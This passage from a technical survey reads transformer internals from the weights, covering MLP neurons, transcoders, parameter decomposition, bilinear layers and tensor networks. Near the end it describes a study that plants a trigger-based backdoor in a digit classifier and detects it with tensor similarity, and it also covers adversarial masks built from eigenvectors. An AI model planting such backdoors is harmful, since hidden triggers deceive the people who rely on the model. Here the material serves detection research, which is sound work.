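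Merullo and colleagues also started their search from heads whose roles were already known. Once they had the right component, they could look for other heads that use the same direction. They report recovering nearly the whole circuit for the name task from weights this way. Someone without that starting point would have to split all 144 heads into components and compare 64 times as many scores, which would include many more chance matches.

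Splitting the weights into components did not work for K-composition between previous-token heads and induction heads, where no one or two components stood out. This is probably because an induction head has to match any of 50,257 tokens, which takes many dimensions, while choosing between a first and a second name takes only one.

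## Reading the parameters of ordinary MLP layers

An attention head in GPT-2 small reads and writes along up to 64 directions, but an MLP neuron reads along one and writes along one. Let $r_m$ be neuron $m$'s row of the folded $W_{in}$, written as a column, $b_m$ its bias and $w_m$ its column of $W_{out}$. The neuron adds

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z_m)\,w_m, \qquad z_m = \frac{r_m^\top x}{\sigma(x)} + b_m$$

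to the residual stream. The product $W_E^\top r_m$ ranks all 50,257 tokens by how strongly their embeddings excite the neuron, and $W_U w_m$ ranks them by how much the neuron raises their logits when it is active. Both lists require only the weights. For all 36,864 neurons they would take up about 15 GB, so an analyst usually computes them as needed.

The signs in these lists are meaningful, unlike those of singular vectors. Negating both $r_m$ and $w_m$ would change what the neuron does, because GELU treats positive and negative inputs differently. A large positive input makes the neuron write along $w_m$, while a large negative input makes it write almost nothing. GELU dips to about −0.17 for slightly negative inputs, so these make the neuron write weakly along $-w_m$.

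### Keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster et al., 2021) calls each $r_m$ a key and each $w_m$ a value. The layer compares its input with every key and returns a sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the input. This resembles attention over a fixed list of 3,072 learned entries, except that there is no softmax, so the weights need not sum to one.

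"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. It interpreted the keys using text as well as weights, by collecting the passages that most activated each sampled neuron and asking people what the passages had in common. In lower layers the passages tended to share wording, such as a final word, and in upper layers they more often shared a topic. It read the values from the weights, by multiplying them by the output embedding. It then checked whether each value's top token was the one that followed the passage that most activated its key. This almost never happened in the first ten layers, but in the upper layers the rate rose to about 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance. The keys and values are therefore related, but a value's top token is a poor guide to what follows in any particular text.

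Keys in GPT-2 small overlap more with the embedding matrix in later layers, whereas token readings of QK circuits get worse with depth. For each layer, Wang measured the percentage of neurons that overlap with the matrix more than chance and subtracted the percentage that overlap less than chance. The difference rises from 8% in layer 0 to 88% in layer 11. Because GPT-2's embedding matrix is also its unembedding, late neurons may be responding to the model's current prediction rather than the identity of the input token. Wang treats these percentages as rough measures because random directions are too lenient a baseline for the embedding matrix.

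### Why the two matrices cannot be multiplied

GELU can be written as $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 (it is the cumulative normal distribution). Leaving out the biases and normalization, the whole layer is then

$$m(x) = W_{out}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\Phi(z)\big)\,W_{in}\,x$$

The diagonal matrix acts as a set of 3,072 gates. If an analyst runs the model on a text, records the gate values and holds them fixed, the layer is linear for that text, just as attention is when its attention weights are frozen. The product $W_{out}W_{in}$ describes the layer with every gate fully open, which does not happen on real text.

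The gates also make features interact. Suppose two features each add 2 to a neuron's input and its bias is −3. With neither feature present the neuron's activation is about 0, with either one it is −0.16, and with both it is 0.84. The neuron responds only to the combination, and adding the two separate effects would give the wrong sign. If the bias were +3, the activations would be 3, 5 and 7, and the effects would add. The reading weights are identical in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from $r_m$ alone whether the neuron detects a combination or computes a sum. Even knowing the bias is not enough if other features in the stream shift the input.

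### Gated layers

Most newer models use gated MLP layers, including all five in the earlier comparison of architectures. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two:

$$m(x) = W_{down}\big(\mathrm{act}(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and act is a function similar to GELU. Each neuron has two reading directions, $g_m$ from $W_{gate}$ and $u_m$ from $W_{up}$, and adds $\mathrm{act}(g_m^\top x)\,(u_m^\top x)\,w_m$ to the stream. The gate direction $g_m$ mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and $u_m$ determines how much it writes and with which sign. If $\mathrm{act}(g_m^\top x)$ has the same positive value on two texts but $u_m^\top x$ is 2 on the first and −2 on the second, the neuron raises the logits of a set of tokens on the first text and lowers them by the same amount on the second.

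A gated neuron has three token lists, one each for $g_m$, $u_m$ and $w_m$. Negating both $u_m$ and $w_m$ leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the list for $w_m$ alone does not show which tokens the neuron promotes. The lists for $u_m$ and $w_m$ have to be read together, as with singular vectors, while the sign of $g_m$ is fixed. Removing the activation function gives a bilinear layer, which has no gates that depend on the text.

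### Weight signatures of neuron roles

The distribution of scores in a neuron's output list can be informative even when its top tokens have nothing obvious in common. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were active on the same inputs. Finding these universal neurons required running the models on a large body of text, but many also stand out in the weights. They tend to have large weights and strongly negative input biases, which keep them inactive on most tokens.

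They then sorted neurons by the distribution of the 50,257 numbers in $W_U w_m$:

| Distribution of effects on the logits | Name | Effect when active |
|---|---|---|
| A few large positive values | Prediction neuron | Raises a small set of tokens |
| A few large negative values | Suppression neuron | Lowers a small set of tokens |
| Wide spread in both directions | Partition neuron | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers another |
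| Almost flat, although $w_m$ is long | Entropy neuron | Changes how confident the model is |

Prediction neurons become common after the middle of the model, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. Entropy neurons write along directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so they have little direct effect on the logits. But a large write increases $\sigma(x)$, the divisor in the final normalization, which shrinks all the other contributions to the logits and flattens the predicted distribution. A static analysis that treats $\sigma$ as a constant would miss this effect.

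### Direct connections between neurons

The composition score between two neurons is $|\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the earlier neuron's $w_m$ and the later neuron's $r_n$. Wang computed it for all 622,854,144 pairs of neurons in different layers of GPT-2 small.

| Absolute cosine of at least | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
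| 0.20 | 13.8 | 140,927 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 55,991 |
| 0.50 | effectively 0 | 2,066 |

The largest value is 0.89. The 140,927 pairs above 0.2 are 0.02% of the total, and most of the other pairs follow the distribution expected by chance. As with the head pairs, some of the excess may come from directions that many neurons favour rather than from specific connections. The absolute value also doesn't show whether the earlier neuron excites or inhibits the later one.

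Wang calls the pairs above 0.5 "wires" and ran GPT-2 on ordinary text to see whether they matter. The activations of wired neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Most wires are therefore not dormant, but the correlation could still arise because both neurons respond to something else in the stream. The number of wires does not grow steadily with model size. GPT-2 Large has 6,001, while the larger Pythia-6.9B has 1,837 among 133 billion pairs.

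Only one experiment switched neurons off, and it tested their connections to heads. Wang ranked neurons by their total composition with the five induction heads of GPT-2 small, then froze the top neurons as he had frozen heads. The top 100 accounted for less than 1% of the model's copying of repeated text. The top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, accounted for 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. In Pythia-160m, the top neurons accounted for 37.1% and random neurons for 5.1%, but the loss on ordinary text also rose by 1.42 nats. Copying is a hard test for this ranking because four of the five induction heads each rank among the three heads in their layer that read least from neurons. Wang acknowledges that the map's connections between neurons remain largely untested.

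### Transcoders

Many neurons have token lists that make no sense because the neuron takes part in several unrelated computations. Models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. They do this by spreading each feature over several neurons, so each neuron serves several features. Anthropic's study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats this as one of two main obstacles to reading weights directly, because a neuron's contribution then depends on the context.

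A transcoder avoids the neurons by replacing the layer. It is a wider network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input while keeping few of its units active at a time:

$$m(x) \approx \sum_f a_f(x)\,d_f + c, \qquad a_f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_f^\top x + \beta_f)$$

Each feature $f$ reads along $e_f$ and writes along $d_f$, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Researchers hope that these units will each have one meaning, which the neurons lack. If feature $g$ is in a later layer, the direct connection from $f$ to $g$ is a fixed number:

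$$V_{gf} = e_g^\top d_f$$

A connection through an attention head is $e_g^\top W_{OV}\,d_f$, multiplied by the attention weight. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined transcoders with sparse autoencoders so that the influence of one feature on another through OV circuits and MLP layers is strictly linear and can be calculated without approximation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of several. The connection from such a feature to a later one is a sum over the layers where the earlier feature writes.

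Training a transcoder requires many recorded inputs and outputs of the MLP layer, but not the layer's weights. The analyst needs the model's weights to follow connections through attention heads or to fold the normalization. The fixed connections are weights of the transcoder, not of the original model, so they may describe a computation that the model does not perform where the transcoder fits the layer poorly.

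### Interference weights

Many of the largest entries in a table of $V_{gf}$ are misleading as evidence of connections between features. A stream with 768 dimensions has only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a transcoder may have tens of thousands of features, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose 24,576 features in an earlier layer write in random directions of equal length. A later feature will then have an absolute cosine above 0.1 with well over 100 of them by chance, and the largest of these will be around 0.16. A genuine connection with a cosine of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from these chance overlaps.

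*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats such interference weights as a central problem for explaining a model in general rather than on one example. A model can tolerate a large connection in its weights between two unrelated features because the connection has no effect on real text if the features never occur together, or if a negative bias keeps the later feature off. Interference probably explains the unrelated tokens that *Circuit Insights* found among a feature's strongest connections. Olah et al. say they studied attribution graphs, which trace the connections active on a single prompt, mainly to avoid this problem.

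*Circuit Tracing* also corrects the fixed connections with data, by multiplying each one by a measure of how strongly the earlier feature is active when the later one is:

$$V'_{gf} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_f\,a_g]}{\mathbb{E}[a_g]}\;V_{gf}$$

The averages are taken over a large sample of text. If a connection of 0.5 joins two features that never occur together, its corrected value is 0. A connection of 0.1 has a corrected value of 0.2 if the earlier feature's activation averages 2 when the later feature is active. This correction removes much of the interference, but it also sets to 0 any connection that matters only on inputs missing from the sample.

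An analyst can also judge a connection by removing it and measuring how the model's loss changes. Doing this for every connection would take too much compute, and the result, too, depends on the text used.

### Splitting the parameters themselves

Parameter decomposition writes a layer's original weights as a sum of components, only a few of which matter on any one input, instead of training a replacement for the layer. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) compares three versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) estimates how much each component contributes to the output on a given input and keeps the largest contributors. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) trains a separate function to predict which components matter. Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) reconstructs the gradients on individual inputs instead of the weights. All three need the weights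 and a set of inputs, and L3D also needs a gradient for each input.

APD stores every component as a full set of parameters. For GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters, 1,000 components would take up roughly 500 GB. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces this cost by splitting each weight matrix into pieces of rank one, which can be grouped into larger components afterwards:

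$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

This resembles a singular value decomposition, but the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

Bushnaq and colleagues developed SPD into adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in 2026. For each token, a helper network gives every piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies each piece by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 may be kept, shrunk or removed.

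Removing any combination of the unimportant pieces must leave the network's output unchanged, not just removing all of them at once. Otherwise, two pieces with large but opposite effects could both count as unimportant, since removing both changes nothing. SPD tries random combinations, and VPD also searches for the combinations that change the output most. Training minimizes this change, along with the number of important pieces, how often each piece is used and the part of the weights that the pieces leave out.

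Their four-layer model has 67 million parameters and the same width and number of neurons per layer as GPT-2 small. Of the 38,912 pieces, 9,972 were in use after training, and an average token needed 205 of them. The loss was 2.71 for the original model, 2.72 with all the pieces present, and 2.94 with only the important ones. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the short explanations leave out much of what it learned. The decomposition is also only moderately robust. A 20-step search for damaging combinations made the output diverge from the original by 0.83 nats, and a 160-step search made it diverge by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

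Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders for the same model. VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but not when the objectives were matched. VPD has a clearer advantage on feature splitting. A larger transcoder tends to divide one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features depends on the size the researcher chose. When the team varied VPD's capacity from half to four times its usual size, the number of pieces in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

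VPD also splits attention weights, and the results raise a problem for analyses that treat each head as a unit. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece, each spread over several heads, together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention, while removing other query pieces made little difference. One head in the layer fits the usual description of a previous-token head, but it performs only part of this computation.

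Once an analyst has found the pieces, they can compute how a query piece and a key piece interact at each distance using only the weights and the sign of each piece's average activation. Finding the pieces is much more demanding. It requires the weights, a large sample of text and many training runs through altered copies of the model, so a researcher who can only read activations cannot do it.

### Testing explanations of single weights

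Another approach to superposition is to train a weight-sparse transformer, in which nearly all weights are fixed at zero, in the hope that the few remaining connections will be simple enough to read one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests this on a Python model with about 99% of its weights at zero and a model of simple stories with about 98%. It compares them with Pythia-70m and with a dense story model that has the same architecture as the sparse one.

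For each sampled MLP weight, they set the weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to identify such positions. To score a function, they kept the weight only where the function returned true, and then only where it returned false. A good function should recover at least 75% of the weight's effect in the first case and at most 25% in the second. It must also return true at no more than half of all positions, which excludes functions that are almost always true.

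For one weight in the Python model, the best function checked whether the current token was "import" or "from", and it recovered the whole effect. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a successful explanation. The last column includes only weights whose explanations passed reliably across ten new text samples.

| Model | Text used to write the explanation | New text | Ten new samples |
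|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first column alone would be badly misleading for dense models, where nearly all the apparent successes depend on the choice of text. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test. The percentages also vary by up to 30 points on the less strict measures depending on which language model writes the functions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

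A successful function identifies when a weight matters but not what it does. The functions also mostly check one token or its immediate neighbours, so a weight that responds to meaning or to something earlier in the text would count as a failure. For one neuron in the Python model, which responds to numbers, the explanations were more detailed than a description of the whole neuron. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the test found separate rules for several of them, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. This level of detail is available only for models trained to be sparse, not for existing dense models such as GPT-2. The test also requires the weights, suitable text, a second language model and many runs for every weight examined.

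## Bilinear MLPs and tensor networks

A bilinear MLP is a gated layer without its activation function. In the notation used above for gated neurons, its output is

$$y = \sum_m (g_m^\top x)(u_m^\top x)\,w_m$$

Writing out the products coordinate by coordinate gives

$$y_a = \sum_{i,j} B_{aij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad B_{aij} = \sum_m w_{m,a}\,g_{m,i}\,u_{m,j}$$

The numbers $B_{aij}$ form a third-order tensor, which is an array with three indices. They depend only on the weights and determine the layer's output for every input. With an activation function, the weights could not be collected into such a tensor, because the input inside $\mathrm{act}(g_m^\top x)$ cannot be separated from them. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, derived the tensor and proposed bilinear layers as a way to bring MLPs into the framework that Elhage and colleagues built for attention.

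In a layer with GPT-2 small's width and 3,072 hidden units, the tensor would have 453 million entries, while the layer itself has 7.1 million weights. An analyst would therefore keep the weights and compute only the parts of the tensor needed.

Sharkey points out that a bilinear layer combines features only in pairs. If the input is a sum of features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, the output is a sum with one term for each pair, and each term depends only on the two features in its pair and their strengths. In a GELU layer, a third feature can change how a neuron responds to the other two.

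### Interaction matrices

Choose an output direction $o$, such as the row of $W_U$ for one token. The layer's output along it is

$$o^\top y = x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \sum_m (o^\top w_m)\,g_m u_m^\top$$

Only part of $Q$ matters. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric matrix $S = (Q + Q^\top)/2$ and an antisymmetric one, $A = (Q - Q^\top)/2$, for which $A^\top = -A$. Since $x^\top A x$ is a single number, it equals its own transpose:

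$$x^\top A x = x^\top A^\top x = -x^\top A x$$

so it must be zero. The symmetric matrix $S$ is the interaction matrix for direction $o$. Two layers with the same interaction matrices compute the same function, even if their weights differ. Exchanging $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$, for instance, changes nothing. Someone who reconstructs a bilinear layer from its inputs and outputs can also recover no more than these symmetric parts.

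A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, so

$$S = \sum_k \lambda_k v_k v_k^\top, \qquad o^\top y = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k^\top x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern that the layer compares with the input. A match raises the output along $o$ if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. The eigenvector's sign has no meaning because the match is squared. Keeping the $k$ eigenvalues of largest magnitude, with their eigenvectors, gives the best rank-$k$ approximation of $S$. The result doesn't depend on how the computation is divided among the layer's hidden units.

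Take a layer with two inputs and the output $x_1 x_2$. Its interaction matrix is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalue +0.5 along $(1, 1)$ and −0.5 along $(1, -1)$. After scaling both directions to length one, the output becomes

$$x_1 x_2 = 0.5\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2 - 0.5\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2$$

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the terms are 0.25 and −0.25 and cancel. If both inputs are 1, the terms are 1 and 0, and they sum to 1. This is an AND gate, and it appears in the weights as a pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign. The gate works only for non-negative inputs, because two inputs of −1 also give an output of 1.

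Every hidden unit is a gate of this kind between its two reading directions, $g_m$ and $u_m$. It contributes an interaction matrix with eigenvalues $\tfrac12(g_m^\top u_m \pm \|g_m\|\|u_m\|)$ times $o^\top w_m$. For perpendicular directions of length one, the first factor is ±0.5 again. If the two directions coincide, the unit computes a square.

Without biases, a bilinear layer gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$ and cannot respond to a single feature in proportion to its strength. Adding biases $b$ and $c$ to the two factors supplies the missing terms:

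$$(g^\top x + b)(u^\top x + c) = (g^\top x)(u^\top x) + (c\,g + b\,u)^\top x + bc$$

The analyst can treat the biases as weights on an extra input that always equals one, so the same decomposition applies. RMSNorm is also easy to accommodate because it divides the input by one number, which divides the quadratic output by the square of that number and leaves the output's direction unchanged.

### Three procedures

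*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) presents three procedures based on this algebra. The choice among them depends on which meaningful directions the analyst already has.

| Known directions | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input features $f_i$ and output features | Compute $f_i^\top S f_j$ for each output feature | The strength with which each pair of input features drives each output feature |
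| Output features only | Decompose $S$ into eigenvectors for each output feature | The input patterns that most raise or lower the feature |
| Neither | Flatten $B$ into a matrix with one row per output coordinate and take its singular value decomposition | The layer's main output directions, each with its own interaction matrix |

The unembedding provides output directions when the layer is close to the model's output. Pearce and colleagues tried the procedure for unknown features on a handwritten digit classifier. The most important output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5. Less important directions were harder to describe.

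### Handwritten digits

Most of their image experiments used a small network with an embedding, one bilinear layer and an output layer, trained on the MNIST digits. They computed one interaction matrix per digit and projected its eigenvectors back onto the pixels. Only a few eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. The negative eigenvectors respond to strokes that suggest another digit. Separately trained models of the same size had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Deleting all but a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by only about 0.01%.

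The eigenvectors also show overfitting. In networks trained without added noise, some concentrate on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Networks trained on noisier images have eigenvectors that look more like digits.

A better test is a task whose rule the researchers know. Pearce and colleagues used one from a public interpretability challenge, in which a network labels an MNIST image "true" if it resembles either one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint about what to look for. The bilinear method does not work on the challenge's original network, so the team trained a bilinear one on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector reproduced the target picture. A single eigenvector covers both the picture and its negative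 because the match is squared. The network needed biases to learn how similar an image had to be, and without them it learned quadratic rules that generalized poorly. The task suits the method very well because its rule is close to the square of one linear function.

They also built adversarial masks, patterns that make the network misread an image when added to it. The leading eigenvector for the digit 3 overlaps with eigenvectors for other digits, so using it as a mask would activate those too. They therefore computed a pseudoinverse, which gives a mask $p$ with $v_i^\top p = 1$ for the chosen eigenvector and $v_j^\top p = 0$ for the others in the set. Computing the mask requires neither training nor running the network. In tests, the masks reduced accuracy much more than randomly shuffled versions did, and more images were misread as the intended digit. Another mask exploited the overfitted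 pixels at the edge of the image. It required a little information about the data, because it covered only pixels active in fewer than 1% of images.

### A negation circuit in a story model

Pearce and colleagues trained a 6-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs and about 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. They then trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers and used the SAE features as directions.

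In layer 4 they found two output features that are active on words such as "not" and "never". One makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely, and the other does the same for "bad" and "hurt". Their output directions are nearly opposite (cosine −0.975). For the feature that favors "good", the largest entries of the interaction matrix pair features for negation words with features that make negative words more likely. Features of the same kind interact little with each other, so the output feature needs both kinds. It makes the model predict something good after a "not" where it would otherwise predict something bad.

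The interaction matrix has two eigenvalues far from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the AND gate. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and the contributions nearly cancel. If a negation feature is also present, the input shifts towards the positive eigenvector. The two eigenvectors predict the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to about 44% of the variance, so the two eigenvectors capture the main mechanism but miss much of the variation in the feature's activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

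A broader measurement covers many features at about two thirds of the depth of three models. One is the story model, and the other two, with 12 and 16 layers (162 and 335 million parameters), were trained on the web text collection FineWeb. On inputs where a feature is active, a single eigenvector predicts its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features have a correlation above 0.75. The averages exclude inactive features, which are harder to predict.

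These figures depend heavily on the SAE. In the 16-layer model, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer, each for twice as long as the previous one. With two eigenvectors, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the SAEs had similar reconstruction errors, which fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The result suggests that an arbitrary output direction does not have a simple interaction matrix, and that the directions must be chosen well.

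Pearce and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation of their method, since in a deep model the useful output directions come from SAEs trained on data. An eigenvector is also not guaranteed to have a single meaning, because eigenvectors, like singular vectors, must be perpendicular even if the patterns that matter overlap.

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) describes features better suited to quadratic layers. Each feature is a product of two linear functions of the activations, and together the features reconstruct all pairwise products of the activations. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) continues this work. These autoencoders also need recorded activations.

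If an analyst drops all eigenvalues of magnitude below $\varepsilon$ from the decomposition, the error on any input is at most $\varepsilon\|x\|^2$, a guarantee that testing on data cannot provide. RMSNorm fixes $\|x\|^2$ at about 768 in a model of GPT-2 small's width, so dropping eigenvalues of magnitude below 0.001 changes the output along $o$ by at most 0.77. Pearce and colleagues suggest that such bounds could support safety claims, though they do not prove any for a language model.

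### From one layer to a whole network

Sharkey had already inserted a bilinear layer into a one-layer transformer. With attention weights frozen, the stream that enters the MLP is the sum of a token's embedding $e$ and the heads' outputs $h_1, h_2, \dots$, each linear in the tokens. Leaving out normalization, the output along $o$ is

$$e^\top S e + 2\sum_k e^\top S h_k + \sum_{k,l} h_k^\top S h_l$$

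The first term contains only the current token. The second combines it with what a head moved from elsewhere, and the third combines the outputs of two heads. Each has its own table of token pairs, such as $W_E^\top S\,W_{OV} W_E$ for a token and a head. With 12 heads, there are 91 distinct pairs of sources. Sharkey left deeper models as an exercise. The softmax still makes the expansion specific to one text.

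Bilinear attention removes the softmax. It computes two sets of attention scores, with separate query and key weights, and multiplies them entry by entry:

$$A_{ij} = (x_i^\top W_{QK}^{(1)} x_j)\,(x_i^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} x_j)$$

The products need not be positive or sum to one, so $A_{ij}$ is no longer a share of the head's attention. Each product is a polynomial of degree 4 in the stream, and multiplying it by the value makes the head's output a polynomial of degree 5. If every layer of a model is a polynomial, so is the whole model, and a single large tensor describes it for every text. A tensor network stores this tensor as a set of small connected tensors, which here are the layers.

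The degrees multiply with depth, so two bilinear attention layers give a polynomial of degree 25, and a stack of $L$ bilinear MLP layers gives degree $2^L$, or 4,096 for 12 layers. At a width of 768, the number of entries in the tensor for those 12 layers would have nearly 12,000 digits. The layers have only 85 million weights, and this number grows in proportion to depth. The full tensor is too large to read, so a method has to analyze it without writing it out.

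Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, developed one such method for stacks of bilinear layers, which they call χ-nets. Their algorithm, ODT, works in three passes:

1. From input to output, it changes the basis between layers so that each layer's tensor is orthonormal, and passes what is left over to the next layer.
2. From output to input, it works out how much the complete network depends on each direction between two layers.
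3. It removes the directions that matter least.

A singular value decomposition of each layer separately would miss this structure, because a layer's output may be large along a direction that later layers do not use. In a three-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers, separate decompositions found 83 to 229 effective dimensions at each connection between layers, while ODT found 2 to 13. About 70% of the dimensions could be removed without any loss of accuracy.

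The network was simpler than its depth implies. In the first two layers, about 90% of each interaction matrix's norm came from products with the constant input, which are linear. Only the last layer mixed features extensively. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels almost as in a one-layer network, and they recovered recognizable digits. They expect deeper models, where several layers may interact in complicated ways, to be harder to interpret, but they did not test the method on such a model in this experiment.

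ODT's running time grows with the fourth power of the width and its memory use with the third. One full layer tensor in 32-bit precision takes about 1.8 GB at a width of 768, and would take about 1.5 TB at DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168 if that model were bilinear.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use the whole tensor to compare two networks $F$ and $G$. Their measure, tensor similarity, is a cosine between the two tensors after removing differences that do not affect the function. It equals

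$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F(x)^\top G(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|F(x)\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|G(x)\|^2}}$$

where the averages run over all inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The calculation goes through the weights layer by layer, so it samples no inputs. The result is 1 only if the two functions are identical up to a positive factor.

They tested it on a hidden backdoor. While further training a house-number classifier, they added a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labeled those images "9". The network then misread 96% of images with the diamond, but its accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the change. The table shows how sharply each measure separates checkpoints saved before the attack from those saved after it, with zero meaning no separation.

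| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on the altered images works best, but only for someone who already knows the trigger. Tensor similarity shows that the network changed and which output changed most. However, the method requires a checkpoint from before the attack, and legitimate training also changes a network. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate detecting a change more thoroughly than tracing it to particular components. They also applied the measure to 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention. It distinguished phases of training that other measures blurred together, but did not show what the model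 had learned in each.

A standard transformer can be written as a single tensor only if that tensor changes with the input. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes TensorLens, which represents the whole model this way, including attention, MLPs and normalization. Computing each tensor requires running the model, as does obtaining a frozen attention pattern. The survey describes interpretability as one of the least developed uses of tensor methods.

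### The cost of giving up the activation function

Using bilinear MLPs seems to hurt performance little at the sizes tested so far. In a 2020 comparison by Noam Shazeer, models of about 120 million parameters performed at least as well with bilinear layers as with ReLU or GELU layers, but slightly worse than with SwiGLU, the gated layer that many current models use. Pearce and colleagues compared 6-layer story models and found a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. The SwiGLU model needed 6% less training to reach the bilinear model's loss. After the same training time, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU.

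The gap is larger in image classification. Dooms and colleagues claim in their abstract that χ-nets match the accuracy of standard networks, but they measured χ-nets at 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers.

Replacing softmax attention is a greater risk to performance than replacing the MLPs. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches to reach the same loss, but Riggs puts the true difference between 15% worse and 10% better. This is partly because bilinear attention added 10% more parameters, and because the comparison ignored the speed advantage that the softmax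 version got from specialized code, which was much faster.

The bilinear variants did much worse at GPT-2 small's size. Riggs suspects that the training setup had been tuned for softmax models of that size, and does not take the result as evidence that bilinear models improve with scale. The 500-million-parameter models also normalize queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation, so even the fully bilinear one is not strictly a tensor network. The 4% figure is therefore limited evidence of how far an exact tensor model would fall behind.

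### Converting trained models

A developer could also train a standard model and remove the activation function afterwards. SwiGLU uses the function $\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(z) = z\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$, usually with $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ the function is $z/2$, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, gradually lowered $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens, and then trained it on another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy that had the same extra training but kept its activation function, and the gap was still shrinking. The attention layers kept their softmax. As with the GPT-2 models without normalization, a circuit found in the converted weights may not exist in the original model.

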